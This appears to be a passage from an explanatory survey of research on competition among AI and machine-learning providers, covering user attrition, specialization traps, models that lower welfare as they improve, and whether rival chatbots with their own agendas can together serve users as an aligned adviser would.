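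In the music example, suppose listeners quit if their loss is above 50. The classical fans, whose loss is 57.76, leave the single service. It then moves to 0.5, where their loss would be 90.25. The average loss among the service's users drops from 14.64 to 0.25, so the company would measure a large improvement even though it has lost a fifth of its listeners.

This can happen even if the groups are the same size and the service treats them equally at first. Hashimoto and colleagues give an example with two groups, one that wants a setting of −1 and one that wants 1. A service at 0 is equally good for both. But if the share of users who stay is $e^{-R}$, even a tiny imbalance grows, and the service drifts toward one of the groups.

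A rival could serve the people who left, but only if it finds out what they want. Suppose a second music service enters after the classical fans have gone. The two services can settle at 0 and 1, where pop fans and mixed listeners get exactly what they want. Even the service at 1 would give classical fans a loss of 81, so they stay away, and neither company gets the data it would need to learn to play more classical music. This outcome is stable, although services at 0.5 and 10 could have served everyone almost perfectly.

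Hashimoto and colleagues propose training the learner to help the people it serves worst. Their method ignores users whose loss is below a threshold and gives extra weight to the largest losses above it. The company needs a rough idea of how small the smallest group might be, but it doesn't need to know who belongs to which group.

The researchers tested the method on a phone-style autocomplete system. Online workers retyped tweets written in either African-American English or Standard American English and then rated the system. From these ratings, the researchers estimated that the method would raise satisfaction when typing African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and the share of people willing to keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction when typing Standard American English would fall slightly. The workers weren't necessarily writing in their own dialect,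 and the researchers simulated the long-run effects instead of observing whether people left. A company using the method also can't give more weight to people who no longer appear in its data.

### The overspecialization trap

*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* describes a similar problem in markets with several learners and calls it the overspecialization trap. A learner can't get better for people it has no data about, and those people don't choose it because it serves them badly.

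The main theorem is that in some markets where habit determines at least half of users' choices, one learner ends up arbitrarily bad for the population as a whole, even though a good model exists. The market in the proof amounts to one where 1% of listeners want only classical music and 99% want none. A service that played 0.1 classical pieces in every ten would have an average loss of 0.99 across the population. But a service whose habitual users are the classical fans moves to playing only classical music, which raises the average loss to 99. Because habit is so strong, most of each group's data goes to the service the group uses by habit, and that service stays closest to what the group wants. People who compare services then make the same choice as those who follow habit.

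Nobody in this market is badly served, though. Classical fans have a service that plays only classical music, and everyone else has one that plays none. The trap hurts the company that wants to expand, and it would hurt people who had to use a service designed for someone else. The pop fans who stayed with the classical service out of habit were in that position. Habit seems to harm users mainly when it keeps them on a service whose other users are unlike them.

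The theorem shows that such markets exist, but not how common they are. If habit matters less, the outcome can depend on where the learners start, and the theorem doesn't apply. Still, there were large gaps in the paper's experiments where habit determined only 30% of choices. The tasks were to predict film ratings, whether people in Alabama were employed, and whether Amazon reviews were positive. In each case, some learners did much worse on the whole population than a model trained on everyone's data.

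### Learning from a rival's answers

The paper's remedy is for a company to query its rivals' models. The company makes up requests that represent the whole population, collects the rivals' answers and trains its own model on them along with its users' data. Developers of language models already do something similar. Stanford researchers, for example, trained the language model Alpaca on answers from an OpenAI model.

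The company's difficulty is deciding which rivals' answers to trust. If one rival is known to be good for everyone, the company can copy it. If most rivals are good, it can use the median of their answers. Even if all of them have specialized, the company can send each request to the rival that similar users prefer, and so combine what the rivals have learned about different people.

The experiments tested this last approach with one learner that queried its rivals and others that didn't. Habit determined 70% of choices. In the employment task, the learner's accuracy for the whole population rose from about 60% to 78%, roughly one percentage point below a model trained on everyone. In the film task, its average squared error fell from about 6.2 to 3.5. The learner needed very few queries. In the employment task, 50 were enough to reach about 78% accuracy in a population of 38,221. Querying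 still helped when the learner sometimes asked the wrong rival.

These figures show how well the learner would serve everyone, but its existing users may not benefit from the improvement. In the original music market with no habit, suppose the classical service gives answers representing the whole population as much weight as its own users' data. Its setting falls from 10 to 6.2. The average loss if everyone had to use it falls from 72.4 to 29.1, but the loss for its actual users, the classical fans, rises from 0 to 14.4. If some pop fans stay with the service out of habit, their loss falls from 69.4 to about 29. A model that can distinguish between kinds of users should largely avoid this conflict, because the service can then play pop to one person and classical music to another.

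### Buying data about other people's users

A company can also pay people to use its service so that it can learn from them. In *Competition over data*, Kwon, Ginart and Zou (2022) simulated 18 predictors that could offer a discount to users they were unsure about. A user who got an offer took it, even if another predictor was better. If several predictors made offers, the user chose one of them at random.

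Buying data made the predictors more accurate on average, but users often got less accurate predictions. In the posture task, the predictors' average accuracy rose from 40.5% without purchases to 46.4% when each could buy data from 400 users. In a task based on insurance customers, the accuracy that users got from the predictor they chose fell from 87.5% to 81.4%. The researchers measured this after the competition had ended, when discounts could no longer draw users to a worse predictor.

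This happens because the predictors become more alike. Suppose that half of all predictors are right about any given user, and that users are well informed ($\alpha = 4$). The average accuracy is only 50%, but 98% of the time, users choose a predictor that is right about them. Now suppose that the predictors buy data and become identical, all of them right about the same 60% of users. Their average accuracy rises to 60%, but the accuracy that users get falls from 98% to 60%, because the other 40% of users have no correct predictor to choose.

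This harm depends on users being good at finding the right predictor. If they choose at random, they get the predictors' average accuracy, so they benefit when the predictors buy data. The largest budget in the simulation was also big enough for the 18 predictors to buy data from up to 7,200 of the 10,000 users. With half that budget, the accuracy that users got in the insurance task fell only from 87.5% to 86.7%, so modest purchases may do little harm.

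A specialized learner that trains on its rivals' answers becomes more useful to people outside its niche. But if every learner does this, they may all start making the same mistakes, and users would then have less to choose from.

### Who gains from specialization

Ginart and colleagues find that competition makes learners worse at serving the population as a whole, while Dean and colleagues find that adding learners makes users better off with the services they choose. Both can be true. A classical fan who is free to use either music service doesn't care how badly the classical one would serve a pop fan. Specialization is mostly a benefit for people who can find the right service and move to it.

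One person can even benefit from several specialized services. Dean and colleagues point out that a group in their model can also be a type of task, so someone might use one chatbot for creative writing and another for homework. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use chatbots, is consistent with this. Average satisfaction with Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek was almost the same, between 3.78 and 3.80 on a five-point scale, although the assistants had different strengths. The survey describes the effort of switching as negligible, since people can just open another browser tab. But a survey of current users provides little information about people who tried a chatbot, found it useless and gave up.

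Habit is a bigger obstacle in web search, where Allcott and colleagues estimated that 34% of users never reconsider their default. Habit probably harms most of these users much less than it harms the pop fans in the music example, because Google and Bing both try to serve everyone. The harm would be greater if search engines specialized.

People with unusual needs can be served badly even if they compare services carefully. When there are fewer providers than groups, some groups have to share a provider, and a small group that shares with a large one has little influence on the service. Its members lose that influence if they quit. Dean and colleagues note that a small group can be served arbitrarily badly even when total loss is as low as possible, because so few people experience the loss.

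Specialization also makes people more dependent on the provider that suits them. If the classical service in the original example shut down, its users would have to turn to the pop service, where their loss would at first be 90.25, worse than the 57.76 they had when there was only one service. If they stayed long enough, the pop service would learn from them and return to 2.4, but if they quit immediately, it would go on playing pop.

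## Better models that leave some users worse served

The services in the previous section differed by accident because they learned from different people. Providers can also differ on purpose, by choosing models that serve the people their rivals' models get wrong. This usually helps users, but users then depend on the providers' models making different predictions, and those predictions may become the same when the models improve.

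### Predicting to beat a rival

Suppose ten people want to know what their apartments will sell for. The apartments look identical on paper, but six will sell for $100,000 and four for $400,000, and each owner is satisfied with an estimate within $20,000 of the price. The standard statistical method, which minimizes the average squared error, estimates $220,000 for every apartment and satisfies nobody. An expert who wants as many satisfied clients as possible estimates $100,000 and gets six. If a second expert gives the same estimate, they get three each, so the second expert does better by estimating $400,000 and getting four.

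Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz study this kind of competition in *Regression Equilibrium* (2019). In one of their illustrations, the standard method is accurate for 20% of users, while a line that ignores an obvious upward trend in the data is accurate for 60%. They prove that, for any given sample of users, there is an equilibrium in which each provider settles on one predictor. Providers reach it if they take turns switching to predictors that win them more users. This guarantee can fail if users insist on the most accurate prediction instead of accepting any that is close enough. Their earlier paper, *Best Response Regression* (2017), covers a simpler contest in which two competitors each try to give the more accurate prediction to as many users as possible. It gives an algorithm for finding the best linear predictor against any given rival.

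For tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, a provider can respond to rivals with only a small change to ordinary training. Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, show that it can weight each user by 1 if no rival is right about them, 1/2 if one rival is, 1/3 if two are, and so on. In one of their simulations, three providers predicted whether criminal defendants would be arrested again. The provider that moved first won the largest market share, 36%, with a model right about less than half of the defendants. It won because it was the only one right about 28.5% of the defendants.

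### When better information makes rivals agree

Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* that better models can lower the accuracy users get when providers compete in this way. They measure model quality by the *Bayes risk*, the lowest error rate a single model could reach with the information available.

Their main example has three services and two possible answers. Suppose each service recommends one film per visit, either a comedy or a thriller. On 60% of visits the user wants a comedy, and the services know nothing else. A single service would always recommend a comedy and be wrong 40% of the time, so the Bayes risk is 0.4.

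On each visit, users choose a service that recommends the kind of film they want. If several do, or none does, they choose among the services at random. If all three services recommended comedies, each would get a third of the visits. A service that switched to thrillers would get the 40% of visits on which people want a thriller, so one service switches. The other two get 30% each and have no reason to follow. Every user can now find the right film, so user error is 0.

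Now suppose all three services can distinguish weekday visits from weekend visits, and the two are equally common. On weekdays, 60% of users want a thriller and 40% a comedy. On weekends, 80% want a comedy. A single service would be wrong on 40% of weekday visits and 20% of weekend visits, so the Bayes risk falls to 0.3.

On weekdays the three services still split, with two recommending thrillers and one recommending comedies, and everyone is well served. On weekends, a service would get only 20% of the visits by recommending thrillers, but it can get a third by recommending comedies like the other two. All three therefore recommend comedies, and none serves the weekend users who want a thriller. These users make 20% of weekend visits, and weekends account for half of all visits, so user error rises from 0 to 0.1.

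Jagadeesan and colleagues prove a general formula for tasks with two possible answers. Let $\alpha(x)$ be the per-case risk, meaning the share of users with the known characteristics $x$ who want the less popular answer. With $m$ providers, user error in equilibrium is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(x)\cdot \mathbf{1}[\alpha(x) < 1/m]\big].$$

The second factor is 1 if the per-case risk is below $1/m$ and 0 otherwise, so errors count only in cases below that threshold. A provider that gives the same answer as everyone else gets $1/m$ of the users, while one that gives a different answer gets the minority, a share of $\alpha(x)$. A provider therefore serves the minority only if $\alpha(x)$ is larger than $1/m$. In the example, $1/m$ is one third. Without information, the risk is 0.4 for everyone, so no errors count. With information, the risk is still 0.4 on weekdays, so those errors don't count,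 but it is 0.2 on weekends, which contribute 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

User error in this formula is never higher than the Bayes risk. The result doesn't support monopoly, because even with the better information, users of the three services do much better than they would with a single service, which would be wrong 30% of the time.

The formula also implies that user error is always below $1/m$, so the possible harm shrinks as services are added. With six services, a weekend thriller specialist would get 20% of visits instead of about 17%, and user error would be zero again. With two equally popular services, a minority can never exceed one half, so neither service ever specializes in serving it, and better information always helps.

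Something similar happens with more than two possible answers. Suppose five services recommend films to a population. In it, 56% of people want comedies, 22% want westerns and 22% want musicals. Each minority is larger than one fifth, so at least one service recommends the films it wants. If better information identifies a group in which only 9% want westerns and 9% want musicals, all five services recommend comedies to that group, and 18% of its members get the wrong film.

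### A famous provider and an obscure one

Jagadeesan and colleagues also consider two providers with unequal reputations. Suppose that when both are right or both are wrong, 80% of users pick the better-known provider. That provider does better by giving the same answer as its rival, because it wins most of the ties, while the lesser-known one does better by giving a different answer. If the minority is large enough to be worth serving, neither can settle on one answer, so in equilibrium both choose at random.

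If $w$ is the obscure provider's share of ties, user error is $\alpha$ when $\alpha < w$. When $\alpha > w$, it is

$$\frac{(\alpha-w)(1-w-\alpha)}{(1-2w)^2}.$$

With $w = 0.2$, reducing the risk from 21% to 19% raises user error from less than 2% to 19%. At 21%, the famous provider nearly always gives the popular answer and the obscure provider nearly always gives the other answer, so almost everyone can find what they want. At 19%, both give the popular answer.

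Unequal reputations can also help users. At a risk of 40%, user error is 22% with these reputations but 40% with equal ones, because the obscure provider has a reason to be different. The reversal seems less common with two providers than with more. With two providers of unequal reputation, user error fell steadily when the researchers improved information by reducing noise or adding features.

### Five image-recognition networks

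Jagadeesan and colleagues tested the result on real data from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They treated 50,000 images as users. The providers had to decide whether each image showed one of four animals (a cat, deer, dog or frog) or something else. All providers in a market used the same pretrained neural network to extract features, and each trained a simple linear classifier on those features to win market share. They repeated the experiment with five networks and with three, four, five, six and eight providers.

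With three providers, users did better when the providers used the VGG16 network than when they used AlexNet, although VGG16 had a substantially higher Bayes risk. With five or eight providers, AlexNet served users better than ResNet50 despite having a higher Bayes risk, but with three or four it served them worse. In a harder version that used all ten categories in the collection, ResNet18 served users better than VGG16 at every number of providers, despite having a substantially higher Bayes risk.

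The reversal therefore isn't limited to invented examples, but it is hard to predict. The experiments also don't show that newer models are worse for users, since AlexNet, the oldest of the five networks, had a lower Bayes risk than VGG16. The researchers measured Bayes risk on the same images they used for training, so it partly reflects how easily a linear classifier can fit those images. The competition was a simulation in which the providers took turns adjusting their classifiers.

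### Whether users can tell who is right

In the film market with zero error, two services always recommend a comedy and the third always recommends a thriller. None of them has any information about any user. People get the right film only because they already know what they want and go to the service that offers it.

This is fine for films, but it wouldn't help someone who wants to know whether a mole on their arm is dangerous. If two apps rate the mole harmless and a third recommends seeing a doctor, this counts as perfect service in the model because at least one app is right, even though the patient is no better informed than before.

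Jagadeesan and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that users can try several providers and find out, imperfectly, which one suits them. Einav and Rosenfeld make the same assumption and describe it as a simplification of what happens over time, as providers build reputations and users learn from hindsight. The assumption seems reasonable for stable tastes, since a person who always wants thrillers will soon find the service that recommends them, but much less so for questions that people ask only once.

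If the services kept their recommendations but users chose between them at random, information would reduce user error from 47% to 33%. Users would still be better off with a single service, which would be wrong 40% of the time without information and 30% with it.

In the paper's intermediate case between these extremes, users choose noisily. A user is $e^{1/c}$ times as likely to pick a provider that is right for them as one that is wrong, where $c$ is the amount of noise. In the film example, this rule gives the following user error.

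| How users choose | Error without information | Error with better information |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick a service that is right | 0% | 10% |
| 10 times as likely to pick a right service as a wrong one | 9.5% | 14.8% |
| Twice as likely | 40% | 30% |

The reversal disappears when users are less than four times as likely to pick a right service as a wrong one. Below that point, a thriller specialist can't attract enough of the people it suits, so all three services recommend comedies even without information. On Ginart and colleagues' scale of how well informed users are, the cutoff is about 1.4, in the middle of the range they considered. The image experiments assume far better-informed users, who are about 22,000 times as likely to pick a provider that is certain of the right answer as one that is certain of the wrong answer.

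Einav and Rosenfeld define welfare as the share of users for whom at least one provider is right, and their experiments show how misleading this measure can be. When two providers predicted arrests, welfare was 0.84 if they could use all the available information about each person and 1 if they could use only two features. A score of 1 means only that the two providers were never both wrong about the same person. They could achieve that without any data if one always predicted an arrest and the other never did.

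Two providers give different answers in these experiments, although they never do in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model when they are equally popular. This is because Einav and Rosenfeld assume that people leave the market if no provider is right for them, so two providers who give the same answer share only the people it suits. If 60% of people want one answer and 40% want the other, two providers who both give the more popular answer get 30% each, and one that switches gets 40%.

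These models are also limited because each provider gives only one answer. A real film service shows a row of titles, so even a monopolist could put a comedy next to a thriller and let people choose. The result is more relevant to services that must give a single answer, such as autocorrect or a translation app.

In the models, every provider also gets the same improvement at the same time. Jagadeesan and colleagues have in mind companies that adapt the same pretrained model in different ways, and they leave open what happens if only one provider improves.

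### Too much of the same content

In the film example, a service that recommends comedies on weekends gains mostly by taking visits from its rivals, which doesn't help users. In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, Raghavan (2024) finds the same problem among people who use AI tools to produce content, such as writers and marketers.

In his simplest example, two producers each make one of two kinds of content, worth 3 and 2. If both make the same kind, they split its value. A producer with no competition would always make the first kind. If a rival makes the first kind with probability $p$, a producer expects $3(1-p/2)$ from the first kind and $2(1-(1-p)/2)$ from the second. These are equal at $p = 4/5$, which is the equilibrium.

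Society does best when each producer makes the first kind with probability $3/5$. Each kind's value counts once if anyone makes it. The two producers then create an expected value of 3 if they always make the first kind, 3.6 in equilibrium and 3.8 at the optimum, so competition achieves three quarters of the possible gain from variety. Raghavan proves that variety increases with the number of producers and with the penalty for making the same thing, but never exceeds the socially best level.

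Raghavan's theorems assume that people can make a tool's output more or less varied by changing their prompts, but can't change which answers it is most likely to give. A producer may therefore want a different tool from its rivals, even if that tool is worse on its own. Raghavan tested this by having language models play Scattergories, a game where players might have to name a fish beginning with S and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. If a rival's chatbot answers "salmon", a second copy that also answers "salmon" scores nothing, while a less reliable chatbot that sometimes answers "snapper" can score. In the experiments, which model did best depended on how strong the competition was.

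Raghavan concludes that AI-generated content is unlikely to stay as uniform as early studies found, at least in markets that reward novelty. His conclusion is more encouraging than the film example, partly because he varies the strength of competition, while Jagadeesan and colleagues vary the quality of the models. In both analyses, more competitors lead to more variety.

### When a new model enters

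Many companies that offer generative AI don't build their own models. *Market Games for Generative Models* therefore separates developers, who make models, from platforms, which each choose one model and compete for users. In this setup, a new model can hurt users even if it is better on average than every existing one.

The paper's example has two platforms and two equally large groups of users. The table shows how well each model serves them.

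| Model | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.625 |
| Second | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.825 |
| New | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

At first, one platform uses the first model and the other uses the second. Each group chooses the platform that serves it better, and average quality is 0.85. When a new model becomes available, both platforms adopt it, and average quality falls to 0.84 because group A gains 0.01 but group B loses 0.03. If one platform had kept the second model, average quality would have risen to 0.855.

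Neither platform gains by keeping the second model when the other offers the new one. Here, a platform earns its share of users multiplied by the quality they get. Going back to the second model would win all of group B and earn 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40, but offering the new model and splitting both groups with the other platform earns 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42. The result is fragile, because a platform that cared only about its number of users would get half the market either way and might as well go back. The loss to users is also small.

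Sometimes the platforms never settle on which models to use. The paper gives an example with three models and three groups that works like rock-paper-scissors. Whichever model one platform picks, the other can pick one that beats it, so they keep switching.

In simulations with image generators, the effect of a new model depended mainly on how much it differed from the existing ones. The researchers adapted one generator into five versions that were good at different subjects, such as cats and dogs or ships and trucks, and created six groups of users with different preferences. Adding a version with new strengths made the market more varied, while adding a strong version that closely resembled the leading one made the platforms converge on it. Adding platforms improved user welfare but never raised it to the best possible level.

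Developers can also train a model so that platforms will choose it. The paper proposes giving more weight in training to groups of users for whom the new model has a good chance of beating the best existing one, and it tests two ways of doing this. When this goal was added to the training objective, the new generator displaced the leading model. Welfare and variety across the market increased, although the generator itself produced a narrower range of images. When the mix of training images was changed instead, the new generator only came close to the leading model, and user welfare fell.

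## Rival AI providers that each have an agenda of their own

The providers in the models so far mostly want to win users, but some AI providers may also care about what users do with their advice. A drug company could sponsor a medical chatbot, or a chatbot's owner could want people to vote a certain way. Such a provider often knows more than the user and can choose what to tell her. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, make the strongest theoretical case that competition solves this problem. They prove that several providers with different agendas can together serve a user about as well as one provider that fully shares her interests.

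### A single adviser with an agenda

Economists study this kind of advice with a model called Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. A sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal in each situation. The receiver knows the rule, draws the right conclusions from what she hears, and chooses the best action for herself based on those conclusions. The sender can't make her believe anything unreasonable, but it can withhold information.

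*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) calculates how much a user can gain from one such provider. She has to guess the answers to some yes-or-no questions, and the provider wants her to say yes as often as possible. Suppose there is one question, whose answer is yes with probability 30%. On her own, she says no and is right 70% of the time. The provider recommends yes whenever that is the right answer, and also in three sevenths of the cases where it isn't. It therefore recommends yes 60% of the time and is right in half of those cases, so she has no reason to reject the recommendation. It recommends no in the other 40% of cases, always correctly. She is still right 70% of the time, but she now says yes in 60% of cases instead of never.

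With several questions, the user still gains nothing if the answers are unrelated to each other. If they are related, advice on one question reveals something about the others, and she can do better than she would alone. But when the provider acts in its own interest, she never gets more than 1.5 times as many answers right as she would without it. In the paper's best example, which has six questions, she gets about 1.26 times as many right.

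### The market alignment condition

Collina and colleagues add rival providers, each of which commits to a "conversation rule" that determines how its model responds to anything a user might say. Committing to a rule is roughly what a company does when it trains and releases a model. The user knows how the models behave, consults them, and then acts. Her payoff and every provider's depend on what she does and on facts she doesn't fully know.

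The *market alignment condition* says that some weighted mix of the providers' interests matches the user's interests. If $u(a,y)$ is her payoff from action $a$ when the facts are $y$, and $U_i(a,y)$ is provider $i$'s payoff, there must be weights $w_i \ge 0$ that add up to 1 and a constant $c$ such that

$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

for every action and every set of facts. The number $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the match.

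Suppose treatment A is worth 0.6 to a patient and treatment B is worth 0.5. Each treatment's maker owns a chatbot that gives medical advice. Each maker gains an extra 0.2 if the patient takes its treatment. Apart from that, both makers want her to get well.

| Treatment | Value to the patient | Value to B's maker | Value to A's maker | Average of the two makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
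| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

B's maker would prefer the patient to take the worse treatment. But the average of the two makers' values is the patient's own value plus 0.1, so the condition holds exactly.

The two biases can cancel out even if one is stronger. If A's maker gained 0.3 instead of 0.2, the biases would cancel with weights of 60% on B's maker and 40% on A's maker. Nobody has to know the weights, because they appear only in the proof.

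### Why a rival offers honest advice

Suppose A is better for half of all patients and B is better for the other half, with the values reversed. Patients can't tell which half they are in, but both chatbots can. A patient who guesses gets 0.55 on average, and one who follows honest advice gets 0.60. The table shows what everyone gets on average, depending on the advice patients follow.

| Advice | Patients | B's maker | A's maker |
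|---|---|---|---|
| Always take B | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Always take A | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Honest | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If B's maker owned the only chatbot, it would recommend B to everyone, and patients would do no better than by guessing. With two chatbots, A's maker gets only 0.55 when everyone takes B. It can't attract patients by recommending A to everyone, since that is no better for them. But if it offers honest advice, patients switch to its chatbot, and A's maker gets 0.70.

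A smaller bias doesn't last either. Suppose B's maker gives honest advice except to a fifth of the patients who need A. Patients then get 0.59 and A's maker gets 0.67, so A's maker still gains by offering honest advice. The two makers undercut each other's bias much as Bertrand's firms undercut each other's prices.

The general proof assumes that the user picks the single provider that is best for her. Suppose she does worse in equilibrium than she would with an aligned model, the one a provider with exactly her interests would offer. Any provider could win her by offering that model, and the result would be the same whichever provider did so. She would be better off, so the weighted average of the providers' payoffs would rise, and at least one provider would gain. That provider would therefore switch, so the original situation can't have been an equilibrium.

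If the mix doesn't perfectly match the user's interests, the average can be off by $\varepsilon$ before the switch and by $\varepsilon$ after it, so the user loses at most $2\varepsilon$ compared with having an aligned model.

In this model, a provider cares about what the user does even if she never uses its chatbot. It offers honest advice to stop a rival from steering her, and gains nothing merely from having her as a user. If providers also wanted market share, the argument would be stronger, as long as users pick the provider that is best for them.

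### Users who consult several models

Collina and colleagues prove two more theorems for users who talk to every provider before they act. One assumes that the user knows how every model behaves, questions them all in the best possible way, and combines their answers without error. It also assumes that an aligned model could tell her which action is best. Honest advice from any provider then leads her to the same action, whatever the others say, so the earlier proof still works and her loss is again at most $2\varepsilon$.

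The remaining theorem requires less skill of the user. In each round of conversation, she reports how good she currently thinks each option is. At the end she picks an option the way SoftMax users pick a provider, usually but not always taking the one that looks best. This slight randomness helps the proof because a tiny difference in what two providers tell her leaves her chance of picking each option almost unchanged, while the same difference might change the choice of a user who always took the best-looking option.

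The theorem also assumes that the user's information and the models' information overlap, so that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. For example, both might have imperfect readings of the same symptom. The theorem's guarantee can fail when the two pieces of information are useful only together. Suppose a treatment works only if two blood markers match, and the patient has one marker's result while the model has the other's. Both estimate a 50% chance of success, so they agree immediately and neither learns anything from the other.

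The guarantee is also very weak for conversations of realistic length. Even if the market alignment condition holds exactly and there are only two options, the formula requires about $10^{28}$ rounds to guarantee the user a result within 0.1 of the best possible. Users would presumably do much better than this worst case in real conversations, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

A second opinion isn't enough by itself, because the providers also have to respond to each other. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defense lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability two thirds. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and her payoffs are the sum of the two lawyers' payoffs. Suppose each lawyer ignores the other. The prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway. The defense lawyer presents every innocent defendant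 and half of the guilty ones in the same way, so defendants in this group are equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge acquits all of them. She gets 5/3 on average, compared with 2 under full information. She would also get 5/3 by convicting everyone, so she gains nothing from hearing both sides.

### Whether real models can be mixed to match a user

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of language models can match a user better than any single model does. In the first test, GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset when instructed to judge like an ordinary person. These scores represented the user's values. It then rescored the scenarios under each of 100 rewordings of the instruction, to represent 100 providers that had tried to match the user and not quite succeeded.

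The best weighted mix had about 52% less average squared error than the best single version. The reduction was about 75% in a second test, which used real people's average film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, or 71% if the weights had to add up to 1. The mixes gave weight to only about 18 of the 100 versions for ETHICS and 26 for MovieLens. A simple average of all the versions did poorly, and for films it was worse than the best single version.

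The third test used OpinionQA, a dataset of American survey answers from people and from nine language models. For each of four surveys, the researchers tried to match the answers of 50 randomly chosen people. The best mix of models was consistently closer to those answers than the best single model.

So a good mix of models often exists even when no single model is a good match. However, these models weren't competing, and their answers are weak evidence of what their owners want users to do. A reworded instruction is also a much milder source of disagreement than a financial interest in a drug. Finally, the tests measured average error, while the theorems depend on the largest error across all actions and facts, which could be much bigger.

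### Simulated competition

The researchers simulated small markets with up to six providers, in which the user picks the provider that is best for her. Each provider began with the advice that suited it best. The providers she hadn't picked then took turns looking for advice that would win her over and benefit themselves, until none could find any. They also calculated the worst equilibrium for the user in each market.

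The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and usually better. In most cases, going from one provider to two helped her significantly. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* adds in its later conference version that competition doesn't always help when the market alignment condition fails.

These markets were very simple. Two were invented, and the third used film ratings, with the average viewer as the user and fans of different genres as the providers. Among romances, for example, *Forrest Gump* has the highest average rating, but romance fans prefer *American Beauty*. The average viewer's ratings of the top two films in each genre differ by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so advice that leads her to the second-best film does little harm.

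Other research on persuasion gives competition more qualified support. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, find that whether competition makes senders reveal more depends on which kinds of information each sender can provide. Their *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016) finds that more competition tends to bring out more information when senders can provide any kind. In a laboratory experiment also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) find that two competing senders revealed more in total than a single sender.

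### Personalized and public models

The theory so far assumes a single user. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to many users with different interests. The paper compares providers that can give each user a personalized model with providers that must offer everyone the same public model, as companies do when they let anyone download a model.

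Suppose two shops want to know which of 100 toys will be this year's bestseller. A shop gets 1 if it stocks the right toy, 0.05 if it stocks none and 0 if it stocks a wrong one. A blind guess yields 0.01 on average, so an uninformed shop stocks none. Two chatbots can identify the bestseller. Each chatbot's owner has invested in a different shop, and gains 0.25 if that shop stocks the right toy and 0.75 if the other shop stocks none.

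With public models, each shop can learn anything the other learns. If neither chatbot reveals the toy, each owner gets 0.75. If one reveals it, both shops stock it and each owner gets 0.25. It is therefore an equilibrium for neither chatbot to reveal the toy, and each shop then gets 0.05 when it could have had 1. It is also an equilibrium for both chatbots to reveal the toy, because neither owner can keep it hidden alone, but both owners prefer the equilibrium in which neither reveals it.

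With personalized models, the owners won't stay silent, because each gains by telling only its own shop the answer. Both shops then learn it, and each owner gets 0.25. The owners would be better off if neither could personalize. Collina and colleagues compare this to a 1988 result by Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives, who showed that competing firms drive prices down to cost when they can charge each customer a different price.

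The general result for personalized models requires each provider's payoff to be a sum of separate parts, one for each user. For every user, some weighted mix of the providers' parts for her must match her interests. Each user then does nearly as well as she would with an aligned model, because a provider can win her with better advice without changing what it tells anyone else. This stays true if a new user arrives whose interests break the condition.

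When models are public, protecting users requires a stricter condition, that each provider's payoff is a weighted mix of the users' payoffs. Providers may then favor some users, but no provider gains from keeping any user ignorant. If a provider can also reveal everything it knows, each user is protected. But adding a single user can remove this protection. In one of the paper's examples, a provider tells its only user everything, then stops telling her anything once a second user arrives whom it would rather keep uninformed. The first user's payoff falls from 1 to 2/3.

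The researchers tested both conditions on OpinionQA, this time with demographic groups as the users. More models gave a closer match, but some groups were consistently harder to match than others. Among political groups, people who called themselves very conservative were the hardest to match. The stricter condition was much further from holding, with an error 30 to 40% larger. The guarantee multiplies that error by a factor that is large when no provider gives much weight to some group. With a single model, the factor was about 7 at best and more than 10,000 at worst. At 7, an error of 0.05 would allow a loss of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding one or two models made the factor far smaller.

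Journalists and researchers can test a public AI model on everyone's behalf, but they can't easily check what a personalized one tells a particular person. This drawback of personalization is missing from the theoretical model, in which each user knows how her own version behaves.

### Biases that all providers share

Competition can't remove a bias that every provider has. Suppose both chatbots' owners gain 0.2 when a patient takes B. Both get 0.75 if everyone takes B and 0.70 if everyone gets honest advice, so neither has a reason to give honest advice. Patients get 0.55, as they would by guessing. In every mix of the owners' interests, B is worth 0.2 more than it is to patients, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The theorem then guarantees patients only 0.4, which is less than they would get with no advice.

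A small shared bias may do no harm. If the owners gained less than 0.1 from B, they would still prefer each patient to take the treatment that is better for her. But AI companies may share stronger interests, such as keeping people in conversation longer or flattering them so that they come back.

Collina and colleagues' main answer is that the condition becomes easier to meet as providers become more varied. Adding providers helps only if the new ones don't share the bias. They leave open how to check whether an existing market meets the condition, and what regulation or financial incentives would encourage providers to meet it.

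### Users who can't tell which advice is good

Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume users make the best possible use of the models and draw the right conclusions from what they learn. In the version where the user picks one provider, they suggest that the user or her employer might sign a contract with that provider after an evaluation period.

Such an evaluation could need a lot of data. If the values in the treatment example are chances of recovery, a standard statistical test needs about 1,500 patients per chatbot to distinguish honest advice (60%) from useless advice (55%), and about 38,000 per chatbot to distinguish it from slightly biased advice (59%). A large hospital might be able to make the first comparison, but an individual patient couldn't make either.

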